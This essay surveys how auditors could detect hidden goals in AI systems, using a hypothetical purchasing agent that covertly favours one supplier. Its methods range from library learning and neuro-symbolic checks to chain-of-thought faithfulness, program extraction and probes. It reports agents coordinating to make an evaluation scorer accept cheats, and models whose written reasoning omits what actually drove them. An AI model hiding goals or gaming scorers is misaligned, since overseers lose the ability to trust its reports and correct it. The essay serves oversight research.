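The second step favours whatever makes the library and the solutions shortest in total. Suppose ten purchasing rules all contain `goods-price + delivery-charge`, which is three symbols long. Writing it out in all ten rules takes 30 symbols. Defining it once as a function takes three symbols and using it ten times takes ten, so the total falls to 13. A system like DreamCoder could therefore learn the concept of a total price without anyone suggesting it.

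DreamCoder learned around 20 functions for working with lists. It first learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the *n*th largest for each *n* in turn. The sorting program makes five function calls. The same program written with only DreamCoder's starting functions makes 32, and Ellis and colleagues call that version cryptic. DreamCoder found the short version in under ten minutes, whereas a brute-force search for the long one would have taken more than 10^72 years.

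It also solved 79.6% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, up from 3.7% before learning. Starting from general-purpose functions and arithmetic, it learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples, building up the basics of vector algebra in the process.

Ellis and colleagues describe the code DreamCoder learns as "naturally interpretable". Three years later, in *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), two of whom had worked on DreamCoder, wrote that its libraries aren't necessarily interpretable. They say that deciphering them takes knowledge of both the subject and the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. A program made of five function calls is easy to follow only for someone who already knows what the five functions do.

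LILO therefore has a language model write a name and description for each learned function. In one case, the program that looks for recurring code had picked out this expression and labelled it `fn_42`:

`(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))`

The language model used some examples of the function's use to rename it `vowel_regex`. The new name then appeared in the code of later functions, which made those functions easier to name.

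The names also improved LILO's performance. The language model that helps it search for solutions solved fewer problems when the library's functions had labels like `fn_42`. In text editing, scene reasoning and drawing, the full system solved more problems than a version of DreamCoder that also used language. This is encouraging because it gives developers who want only a better problem-solver a reason to make the library readable too.

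The names are still guesses, though. LILO's library expresses "consonant" as `not vowel_regex`, and the language model gave the name `replace_consonant_with_substring` to a function that uses this expression. Taken literally, "not a vowel" also covers hyphens and digits. The difference wouldn't show up in exercises on ordinary words, so good results on those wouldn't be evidence that the name is accurate. The library is small enough that a reader can spot the problem by tracing a few short definitions.

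### Is the trouble in the matrices or in the world?

These libraries are tiny compared with what a language model learns. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), argues that knowledge that broad would be hard to read in any format. Researchers have fully worked out how some small neural networks operate, even though those networks are also made of matrices, the large grids of numbers that people often blame for the difficulty. Large language models are harder to understand because people write about everything that exists and much that doesn't, so a model has to encode an understanding of the whole world to predict text well.

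1a3orn also thinks matrices may be the most readable option. The other known way to build general intelligence is a brain, whose neurons fire at different times and whose connections are very hard to measure. Anyone with a neural network's file can look up every number in it.

1a3orn therefore predicts that any system that matches current language models at predicting text will be very difficult to interpret, at least initially. That seems likely, but some formats could still be much easier to interpret than others. DreamCoder's sorting program does the same thing whether it is written with five calls or 32, but only the shorter version makes sense at a glance. The breadth of the subject probably sets a minimum amount of reading, and a bad format can add a lot to it.

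In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) makes a similar point by asking whether the programmers of an advanced AI would write facts like "tires are usually black" into its code. If they did, the code would become enormous, because not all tires are black, muddy ones don't look black, and everything else in the world has exceptions too. If they didn't, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that discovers such facts itself. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model that few people would call readable.

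In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He reasons that learning is a kind of compression, and that a perfectly compressed file has no patterns left for a reader to notice. He calls the essay intuitive speculation.

DreamCoder doesn't fit this argument well, since its code became clearer as it was compressed. This is probably because it saved space by defining reusable functions, as a human programmer would, and stopped far short of the maximum possible compression. A zip file instead saves space by recoding the characters, which makes the text unreadable.

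Wyeth's more important point is that a language model's initial training objective doesn't settle what the trained model will try to do, even though people know exactly what that objective is (predicting the next piece of text). He suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem. If he is right, an auditor could read every line of such a learner's original code and still not know the goals of the system it became.

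### What Legg's theorem covers

Wyeth supports his argument with a theorem that people often cite in these debates, sometimes to support claims it doesn't prove. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

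The theorem says that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. (The "about" covers a constant that doesn't depend on *n*.)

The proof uses a sequence designed to make the predictor fail. For example, one predictor guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence starts with 1, so the first guess is wrong. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next digit is 1. The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that this predictor gets wrong every time.

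The same trick works against any predictor. A program can generate a sequence the predictor gets wrong by running the predictor and flipping its answer, so the program needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor 1,000 bits long will therefore fail on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 1,000 bits, and can't learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits.

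The theorem is about predicting every possible sequence, not just one kind such as English text, so it doesn't imply that a predictor must be as complex as the particular data it handles. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a million random digits are followed by endless 0s, a program that always predicts 0 will be right about every digit after the first million.

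It also doesn't cover the sequences that matter most in practice. Legg proves that one short program can learn every sequence that can be computed reasonably quickly, meaning that the *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps once *n* is large enough. This program is too slow to use because it tries out all possible short programs. By the hundredth digit, it could need around 10^60 steps to make its next prediction. But it is short, so only sequences that nobody could feasibly compute require a long predictor. Legg notes that a similar limit applies if complexity includes computing time, but a slow program can still be readable.

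The theorem also measures only the length of the predictor's fixed program, not what the predictor learns while running. GPT-3's training program would be short. Wyeth recognises this and instead applies the theorem to the trained language model, which keeps learning from the text users give it.

Most importantly for an auditor, something long can still be readable. A telephone directory is long and hard to shorten, but anyone can read any line of it. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, gives the example of Wikipedia, which is too complex to hold in one's head but which people can still navigate one article at a time. This is a good answer to the theorem, but Wikidata shows the answer's limits, because two Wikidata pages can each look fine and still contradict each other.

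Legg also shows that once *n* reaches something like 1,000, no proof can establish that a given program can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, even if the program can. This limits what people can prove about how much a predictor can learn, but it doesn't stop them from proving that a purchasing agent will never give one supplier more than 40% of the year's spending.

### Keeping the goals readable

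A 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky prompted Byrnes's question. Yudkowsky doubted that people could make 175 billion inscrutable numbers secure against users who try to get around a model's restrictions. Byrnes took him to mean that developers had made a bad choice and could have built something clearer.

One commenter defended that view with an analogy to software security. Programmers who write in a formal language and stick to well-understood patterns can often prove that the result is secure, but they will find it very hard to prove the same of an unknown program they downloaded. The commenter's remedy was to restrict how people build a system so that it never contains parts nobody can analyse. Byrnes largely agreed about software. For instance, it's easy to write a program that will definitely stop, but sometimes impossible in practice to tell whether someone else's program will.

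Part of this argument is out of date. Claude's proofs for 123 existing libraries covered compiled code that nobody had written with proofs in mind. But people designed those libraries, whereas nobody designs a hidden goal in a trained network, and such a goal is harder to define than a crash.

Other commenters suggested that only an AI's goals need to be readable. Nobody would have to understand the knowledge it had learned, as long as its goals were clear and separate from that knowledge. Early AI safety researchers had hoped for something like this, where people would write the goals and a mathematical proof would guarantee that the system kept them as it improved itself. But in language models, any goals they have are mixed up with their knowledge in the same network.

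Even a clean separation would not solve the grounding problem. If the purchasing agent had to learn for itself what a total price is, it could again leave out delivery charges and favour B while pursuing a goal the auditor had approved. To check the goal, the auditor would have to understand at least what the agent had learned about total price.

### A world model in Python

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes a way to make the knowledge readable as well. The method would learn a model of the world that people could study much as they study a vast codebase or a new physics textbook. The model would contain no agent and pursue no goals. Ruthenis hopes people could use it to find, among other things, ways of interpreting neural networks.

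Like DreamCoder, the proposal relies on compression. The shortest description of the world should define each general idea once and reuse it, because repeating it would add length. To keep the description readable, the method would measure its length in a language people know, such as Python. If Python described the world poorly, the method could define a better language, but it would have to do so in Python, and the definition would count towards the length. Simple definitions would add the least, while a large neural network would add a lot because every one of its numbers would count. A reader could then start from familiar terms and learn the new ones a step at a time.

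Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models largely failed. Ruthenis's explanation is that a set of symbols is hard to improve in small steps, and that systems designed to make this easier end up resembling neural networks. On this view, only the finished model would have to be symbolic, and the learning process could use any method that works.

Ruthenis offers the way people understand complicated things, by breaking them into parts, as evidence that readable world models are possible. Clancey's physicians often couldn't justify their own rules, which weakens this evidence. Ruthenis grants that some of what people know may be accessible only to intuition, but expects an artificial model to be completely understandable.

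Shortness also doesn't guarantee clarity. Programmers sometimes compete to write the shortest code, and the winning entries are notoriously hard to read. Ruthenis expects this problem to some degree but thinks practical adjustments could control it. Nobody has yet tested this in a model that covers the whole world.

The programme is still almost entirely theoretical. It has three main problems, and in September 2025 Ruthenis considered the theory well developed only for the first, which is how to find a general concept, such as a cell, from data about its parts. The second is how to recognise a known concept in an unfamiliar form, and Ruthenis had ideas about it but no mathematics. The third is how to sort raw data into examples of the same thing. Ruthenis had barely worked on it, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* consists of preliminary thoughts about it.

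A later progress update reports promising work on the first of five steps, defining mathematically what a well-structured world model is. Ruthenis gave the theory about a 50% chance of being complete by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. Someone would still have to turn the theory into a program that runs in a reasonable time, which Ruthenis says could require an insight as big as deep learning.

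## Does joining neural networks to symbols expose the system's goals?

Ruthenis hopes to make everything a system learns about the world readable. Hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, are less ambitious. Networks do part of the work, and people can read the symbols and rules that do the rest. How much this tells an auditor about the system's goals depends on how the parts fit together. The purchasing agent could use any of these arrangements:

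| Arrangement | What people can read | Where a preference for supplier B could be |
|---|---|---|
| A network turns suppliers' documents into symbols, and rules use the symbols to choose a supplier | The symbols and the rules | In what the network counts as, say, `urgent` |
| A language model writes a purchasing plan, and a symbolic checker rejects it if it breaks the company's rules | The plan and the rules | In the model's choice among plans that pass |
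| Software looks for the orders that best meet a written objective, according to a learned model of the market | The objective | In the learned model's predictions, or in what it treats as "total cost" |

Someone could also write the preference into the readable part, but an auditor could then find it there.

### Four sums and three ways to read them

When a network supplies the symbols, the rules can be perfect and the answers correct even though the symbols are wrong. Suppose a network looks at images of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labels each one, and a fixed rule adds the labels of two images. Nobody tells the network which digit is which. It learns only from whether the total is right, and the training data contain four sums:

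`0 + 0 = 0`
`0 + 1 = 1`
`2 + 3 = 5`
`2 + 4 = 6`

The first sum forces the network to label a 0 correctly, because only 0 gives 0 when added to itself. The second then settles the label for 1. But the other two sums require only that the labels for 2 and 3 add up to 5, and that those for 2 and 4 add up to 6. As *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) points out, that leaves 2, 3 and 4 open. The network can label every 2 as "3" if it also labels 3 as "2" and 4 as "3". It can't label 2 as "0" or "1", because 4 would then need a label above 4. Three readings fit all the data perfectly:

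| Label for 2 | Label for 3 | Label for 4 | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The two wrong readings are reasoning shortcuts, meaning that the system gives right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. More images of the same four sums wouldn't help, since every reading already gets them right. The mistakes appear only with a new sum such as 3 + 4. Until then, if a system used the last reading, its explanation for its answer to 2 + 3 would list the digits as 4 and 1.

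Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained three common kinds of hybrid on this task. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits, with very high confidence in their labels. They got almost none of the new sums right.

More variety in the data would solve the problem in this case. A single example of 2 + 2 = 4 rules out both shortcuts, which would give 6 and 8. But variety isn't always enough. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on every possible pair of digits from 0 to 9. Among those that learned to add almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had still learned a shortcut, depending on the kind of hybrid. These networks looked at both images at once, so they could label a 3 and a 5 as two 4s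 without changing the total. When the networks had to process each image separately, none learned a shortcut.

Some rules leave room for shortcuts however the network processes its input. A self-driving car might have this one:

`IF pedestrian OR red-light THEN stop`

A network that labels every pedestrian as a red light will stop correctly every time. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into people. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues also tested a hybrid system on real dashboard-camera images, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71 out of 100 for its actions and 39 for its concepts.

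None of these networks was hiding a goal. Their training rewarded right answers, and the wrong symbols gave right answers too. But an auditor who is looking for a hidden goal would face the same difficulty. Suppose the purchasing agent has this rule:

`IF urgent OR sole-supplier THEN skip the price comparison`

A network learns to supply both symbols from records of which orders managers approved without comparing prices. At the time, B was the only supplier of the parts it sold, so the network could label everything with B's letterhead `urgent` and never make a mistake about whether to compare prices. If B later starts selling goods that A also sells, the agent will keep skipping the comparison and B will win orders it should have lost, while the log shows an urgent order and a sensible rule.

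A formal proof wouldn't reveal this either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), explains that engineers who verify a hybrid often have to use a trained network to define terms such as "pedestrian". One could prove that the purchasing agent always compares prices unless an order is urgent or has only one possible supplier, but "urgent" would mean whatever the network labels `urgent`. The proofs about BDI agents had a similar gap, because they took the agent's beliefs as given.

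### How well do the remedies work?

Developers can check for shortcuts before training, because the rules and the data largely determine which shortcuts are possible. One tool estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for every shortcut the rules permit and then adds constraints until none remain. Explicit rules are an advantage here, since nobody can run such a check on a task whose rules are unknown.

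Adding a second task can help. If the network must also get the digits' products right, both shortcuts in the four-sum example fail, because one gives 9 for 2 × 4 and the other gives 4 for 2 × 3. In experiments by Marconato and colleagues, networks that learned sums and products together scored at least 98 out of 100 for their digits, whereas those that learned only sums scored about zero. But there may be no natural second task for a concept like "urgent".

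The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, for example by having people mark which images show a 2. Labels cost money, and a few may not be enough. In a harder test, the researchers trained networks on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Without any remedy, all three kinds of hybrid scored below 1 out of 100 on the digits but between 85 and 99 on their sums. The researchers then tried labelling some digits, requiring the network to reconstruct its input image, and encouraging it to use all the labels equally often. The best combinations raised the digit scores of two kinds of hybrid above 95, but the third never scored above 62.

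On the driving images, concept labels raised the concept score from 39 to about 61 and lowered the action score from 71 to 68. Some of the labels were poor, which limited what a network could learn from them.

Other methods need fewer labels. One ties each concept to one or a few examples and labels new inputs by their similarity to these. According to Marconato and colleagues' survey, this prevented all shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes but not in driving. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) adds that earlier versions needed a new hand-designed training objective for each task. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses an ontology to guide the network towards plausible concepts without concept labels. It also says that shortcuts undermine the safety argument for building hybrids.

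BEARS, the method in the 2024 paper, is meant to flag shortcuts rather than prevent them. It trains several networks on the same task, rewarding them for disagreeing about the symbols while still getting the answers right. In the four-sum example, one network might label a 2 as "3" and another as "4", so their averaged prediction for 2 is uncertain, but they all have to agree about 0. This roughly halved the gap between the system's confidence in its labels and their accuracy. It also showed where a human label would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen this way raised concept accuracy above 90%, while accuracy levelled off at about 75% with other ways of choosing. An auditor of the purchasing agent could use the same method to discover that "urgent" is a doubtful symbol without having to suspect it first.

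Shortcuts may also be rarer in ordinary conditions than in tasks designed to produce them. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained networks on standard digit arithmetic and made 40,000 checks of their answers. A network got the right answer from the wrong digits in only 94 of them. All 94 were multiplications with a product of 0, where one digit has to be 0 and the other can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, the shortcuts occurred with 7 instead. About two-thirds of them would be expected from random misreadings alone.

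These figures aren't directly comparable with the 83–100%, because they count single answers rather than networks that had learned a shortcut. Still, they suggest that an auditor who understands the rules can often predict where the symbols will go wrong. Xu's analysis also identified 12 other places where shortcuts were possible, but none occurred.

Large pre-trained models might reduce the problem further, because they have probably already learned to tell apart simple things such as colours and shapes. Marconato and colleagues expect some benefit but cite evidence that these models still misidentify some basic visual concepts. The problem is harder for systems that learn their rules as well as their symbols, because they can get the right answers by combining wrong symbols with wrong rules. Labelling the symbols doesn't guarantee that the rules will be right.

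### What else a symbol can carry

A symbol may also carry other information even when its meaning roughly matches its name. Researchers have studied this mostly in concept bottleneck models, which score an input on a list of named concepts and then predict an answer from the scores. The design is meant to let people see the reasons for an answer and correct a wrong concept. But the scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and small differences in a score can affect the answer.

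Suppose the purchasing agent scores supplier A at 0.91 for `reliable` and supplier B at 0.97. Both suppliers are reliable, so anyone who checks the concept will find it accurate. But if the network gives only B scores above 0.95, the next step can learn to treat such scores as a sign that the supplier is B. The agent could then use the `reliable` score to favor B, and someone checking the concept's name and accuracy would not notice.

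A concept in a model can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a simple example, in which a model processing a picture of a person uses the concept "young" to encode the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict that the person is male. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as the tumour's grade, which doctors can judge from a biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list of concepts. The model might learn to encode signs of spread in its score for the tumour's grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread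 that the model uses.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much information about the answer is in a concept's score with how much is in its true value. Leakage got worse when training put little weight on getting the concepts right. One way to prevent it is to train the two steps separately and round every score to yes or no. In the purchasing example, A and B would then both be scored as reliable.

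However, rounding can make a model much less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete, which it usually is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that some leakage is worth having, as long as the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts. It also points out that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its answers using an incomplete list. Accepting some leakage is reasonable for someone who wants accurate predictions that experts can correct. For an auditor, though, useful leakage is still an unnamed influence, and a model could predict accurately and respond properly to corrections while favouring B.

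A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored close to zero because its concepts carried no extra information, but it predicted the answer from the image rather than from those concepts. In terms of the four conditions, shortcuts make a system poorly grounded, while leaks and bypasses make its readable part incomplete.

### Plans that pass every check

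A network can also propose plans or programs for symbolic software to check. Claude wrote proofs about open-source libraries this way, and Rocq rejected any invalid step. A checker can give the same kind of guarantee about a purchasing plan.

But blocking a forbidden action is different from revealing a goal. Suppose the company places ten equal orders a month with suppliers A, B and C, and the checker rejects any plan that gives one supplier more than four. Six ways of dividing the orders pass:

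| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

A language model that favours B can give it four orders every month, and the checker will approve every plan. The limit prevents B from getting more than 40% of the orders, but nobody can tell from it why B keeps getting the maximum.

An auditor would learn more from a year's plans than from any one of them. B gets four orders in half of the permitted divisions. If the model chose among them at random, the chance that B would get four orders every month for a year would be 1 in 4,096. But a good purchasing agent doesn't choose at random, and B may have been cheapest all year. The auditor would still need something like Ward and colleagues' test, which changes the circumstances to see whether the preference persists.

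Rejected plans are useful evidence too. If the model keeps proposing six orders for B, a log of rejections will show it, but a checker that requests another plan without recording the rejection loses that evidence.

When the proposal is a program, its names can mislead. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe "symbol hallucinations", in which a language model writes a program that gets the answers right even though its symbols are badly grounded.

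### Does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can include goals as well as steps, so an auditor may be able to read a model's goals without decoding its weights. For example, the purchasing agent might write, "B needs the business, so I'll put this order through as urgent." How useful this is to an auditor depends on how often the model writes down what actually influenced its answer.

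Researchers usually test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. For the purchasing agent, the hint might be a note saying that the manager likes B.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. For some kinds of hint, the models did so as little as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). The latter paper also reports a follow-up with six kinds of hint and 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints came up in 87.5% of the thinking texts, which the models produced before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers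 that users see.

So an auditor should ask for the thinking text and not rely on the explanation in the answer alone. But the 87.5% probably overstates how often the models gave their real reasons, because it comes from a keyword search. A model that wrote "the note recommends B, but I'll ignore it" and then chose B because of the note would count as having acknowledged it.

Models also give unreliable reasons when no artificial hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes would explain both answers better than either argument. Models trained to think at length did better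 on this test but still weren't entirely reliable.

*Lie to Me* (2026) also discusses the difference between faithful reasoning and reasoning that people can monitor. A chain of thought can seem faithful in what it includes and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out an important factor. If the note about the manager determined the purchasing agent's order, a truthful paragraph about A's late deliveries would be little help.

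One way to ensure that a model's written steps produce its answer is to have the model translate the problem into a formal program and let a solver compute the answer from it. The program may still not show why the model wrote it that way. *Lie to Me* notes that this kind of approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which people can't translate into symbols.

Despite these limits, investigators already rely on written reasoning to work out what AI agents were trying to do. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of an incident involving a large number of OpenAI's agents. METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning and their messages to one another, and concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how an evaluation was scored. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, adds in *Brief independent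 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents worked together for days on ways to make the scorer accept cheats.

This is stronger evidence than a single model's account of itself. The agents needed the messages to coordinate, so what they wrote affected what other agents did, and investigators could compare the messages with the actions that followed. But the investigators reportedly had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity, so they couldn't test the agents' reasons by rerunning their decisions, which Debrief could do for the simulated fighter pilot.

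### A readable objective and an unreadable model of the world

Some of Byrnes's commenters thought only an AI's goals need to be readable. To make them readable, software could keep a written objective separate from a learned world model. It would use the model to predict the outcome of each possible action, score those outcomes against the objective, and choose the action that scores best.

This would make some checks much easier, because an auditor could replace the purchasing agent's objective and see whether its choices change. If it still favours B after the auditor changes "lowest total cost" to "fastest delivery", either B is also fastest or something other than the objective is affecting its choices.

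However, the grounding problem remains, and the search for good actions can make it worse. Suppose that throughout the training data, the company's month-end ledger amount equals what it really pays. The model could then use either amount for "total cost" and predict equally well. But an agent that minimises the ledger amount has a reason to prefer suppliers that bill for delivery after the month ends, as B does. This is much like a reasoning shortcut, except that the agent now searches for actions that exploit the difference between the two amounts.

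Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might fool the camera, so the AI's model could contain the fact that the diamond is gone while the predicted image still shows it in place. People want the AI to report that the diamond is gone, but if they train it with answers based on the camera, it may learn to report what a person watching the camera would believe.

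The search can also bias the agent toward B by leaving out A. Software can't consider every possible set of orders, so it might use another network to suggest promising ones. If that network rarely suggests A, the agent will seldom choose A, even with a perfect objective and perfect predictions. The auditor would have to check how the agent generates options as well as how it scores them.

### An AI without goals of its own

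*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that has no goals in the world. This "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference program that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would be trained to explain what people do and say, rather than to imitate or please them.

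One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail. When another AI proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the system would block it if that probability was above a chosen limit. People could read the limit and the question the Scientist AI was given, but large neural networks would still do most of the computation needed to answer it.

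Like the purchasing checker, this guardrail would block actions without necessarily revealing why an agent proposed them. Overpaying B by $8 would probably pass, since it isn't a serious harm. But an auditor could also ask the Scientist AI questions that a rule checker couldn't answer, such as how likely it is that the agent is trying to benefit B. The answers could be very useful if the probabilities were accurate, but the auditor would be relying on one network's estimates about another and would need a way to test them.

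*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) predates Scientist AI but makes what is still one of the main objections to this kind of proposal. Systems that act are more useful than systems that only answer questions, so companies have strong reasons to build them. It's also easy to turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then taking that action. The agent's aim might be easy to read if a person typed it in, but the predictor's lack of goals would no longer make the whole system safe.

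Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper describes a design and a research plan, not a working system, so it isn't evidence that training can produce a capable predictor without goals. An auditor would find it hard to confirm by inspection that a predictor has no goals, because failing to find a goal in a network doesn't show that it has none.

### Proving that an action is safe

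*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Tegmark, asks for a proof instead of a probability wherever possible. The approach has these parts:

1. a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
2. a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

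A proof that no order can break the 40% limit could work even if the agent remained unreadable, because it covers the agent's effects and not its motives. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show what the agent would do without the limit.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world won't be available in the near term. No model of the human body, for example, is complete and accurate enough to prove that a given molecule is harmless. Even with a good model, people would need precise measurements of the situation they apply it to. Dickson doubts that better AI will soon remove these obstacles.

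Recent progress supports both sides. Claude's proofs show that the labour of proving things is now much less of an obstacle, but they were about software, whose instructions have exact meanings. A supplier's behaviour has no such exact specification, so a proof about what supplier B will charge next month would need assumptions about how B behaves. These assumptions would at least be written down, so someone who knows B could object to them.

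### Replacing the network with a program

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose a way to avoid having an unreadable part. They would let a neural network learn a task, use automated tools to extract what it learned as an ordinary program, and then prove that the program meets its specification. People would run the program and discard the network.

An extracted program has a big advantage over written reasoning because the agent would actually run it, whereas a chain of thought accompanies the computation it is supposed to explain. If the network had learned to favour B and the extraction was accurate, the preference would have to be somewhere in the code. If the extraction missed it, the agent would stop favouring B.

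In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry numbers forward between steps, on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their software then looked for a pattern in those numbers, replaced them with whole numbers or bits, and searched for a short formula that gave the same results. It turned 32 of the 62 networks into working Python programs. GPT-4 wrote working programs for 30 of the same tasks, but failed on 13 that the software solved.

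One of the tasks was to add two binary numbers. A person doing this on paper starts at the right and carries a 1 whenever a column adds up to 2 or more. The extracted program did the same. One of its variables had an uninformative name but always held the carry. Nobody had given the software a rule for carrying, but someone who knew how to add could recognise the variable's purpose from the code, much as an auditor could work out what G31 stood for in the renamed purchasing rules.

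The method has only been shown to work on small tasks that have a short exact solution. A language model's knowledge of suppliers, tone and office politics may have no short exact form, and a program that captured all of it could be as hard to read as XCON. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), a later paper by Michaud, Tegmark and Asher Parker-Sartori, describes attempts to cut individual skills out of larger networks and reports that the skills often weren't confined to one separable set of parts. A preference for B might be spread through a network in the same way, which would make it hard to extract as a rule.

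## How well does neural interpretability find hidden goals?

Auditors who can't turn a network into a readable program can still study what goes on inside it while it runs. Suppose the purchasing agent is a language model. It reads and writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often thousands, called an activation. Later layers work from these lists, so if a preference for supplier B affects an order, it has to affect some activations first. The auditor can record every number, but none is labeled with what it represents.

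### One question at a time

A probe is a simple classifier that sorts activations into two categories. It usually multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The auditor trains it on examples whose category is already known. For the purchasing agent, these could come from a copy instructed to favour B on half its orders.

The probe will learn whatever best separates the two halves, which could be favouritism or the presence of the instruction. If it learns to detect the instruction, it would find nothing in an agent that favours B without being instructed to.

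Most of a probe's alarms can also be false when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose the agent placed 10,000 orders last year and favoured B in 20 of them. A probe that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also flag about 100 honest orders, so five out of six alarms will be false. Checking the 120 flagged orders is still much less work than checking all 10,000.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites probes that detected when "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular signal appears, stopped behaving well. The people who built those probes knew what they were looking for. A probe for favouring B would not detect an agent that times its orders to earn a manager a bonus.

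### Splitting activity into features

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a question in advance. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation from only a few features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the usual motivation, the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a network represents more features than there are numbers in each activation, so the features overlap and each neuron (one of the network's units) helps represent many of them.

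In a made-up miniature, a network might track three things with only two numbers:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| supplier B | 1 | 0 |
| urgent | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| low price | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither number can be interpreted by itself. An urgent order involving B gives 0.5 and 0.87, the sum of the first two rows, and the autoencoder has to recover the features from those two numbers. "One B and one urgent" fits, but so does "two B, two urgent and one low price", because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, so it picks the first answer. That is usually a reasonable choice, but it would be wrong if the network really was using all three.

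People find out what a feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. An auditor of the purchasing agent might find a feature for B's letterhead and notice that it is active just before the agent marks orders `urgent`. If the auditor then suppressed that feature and the orders changed, that would be a strong lead.

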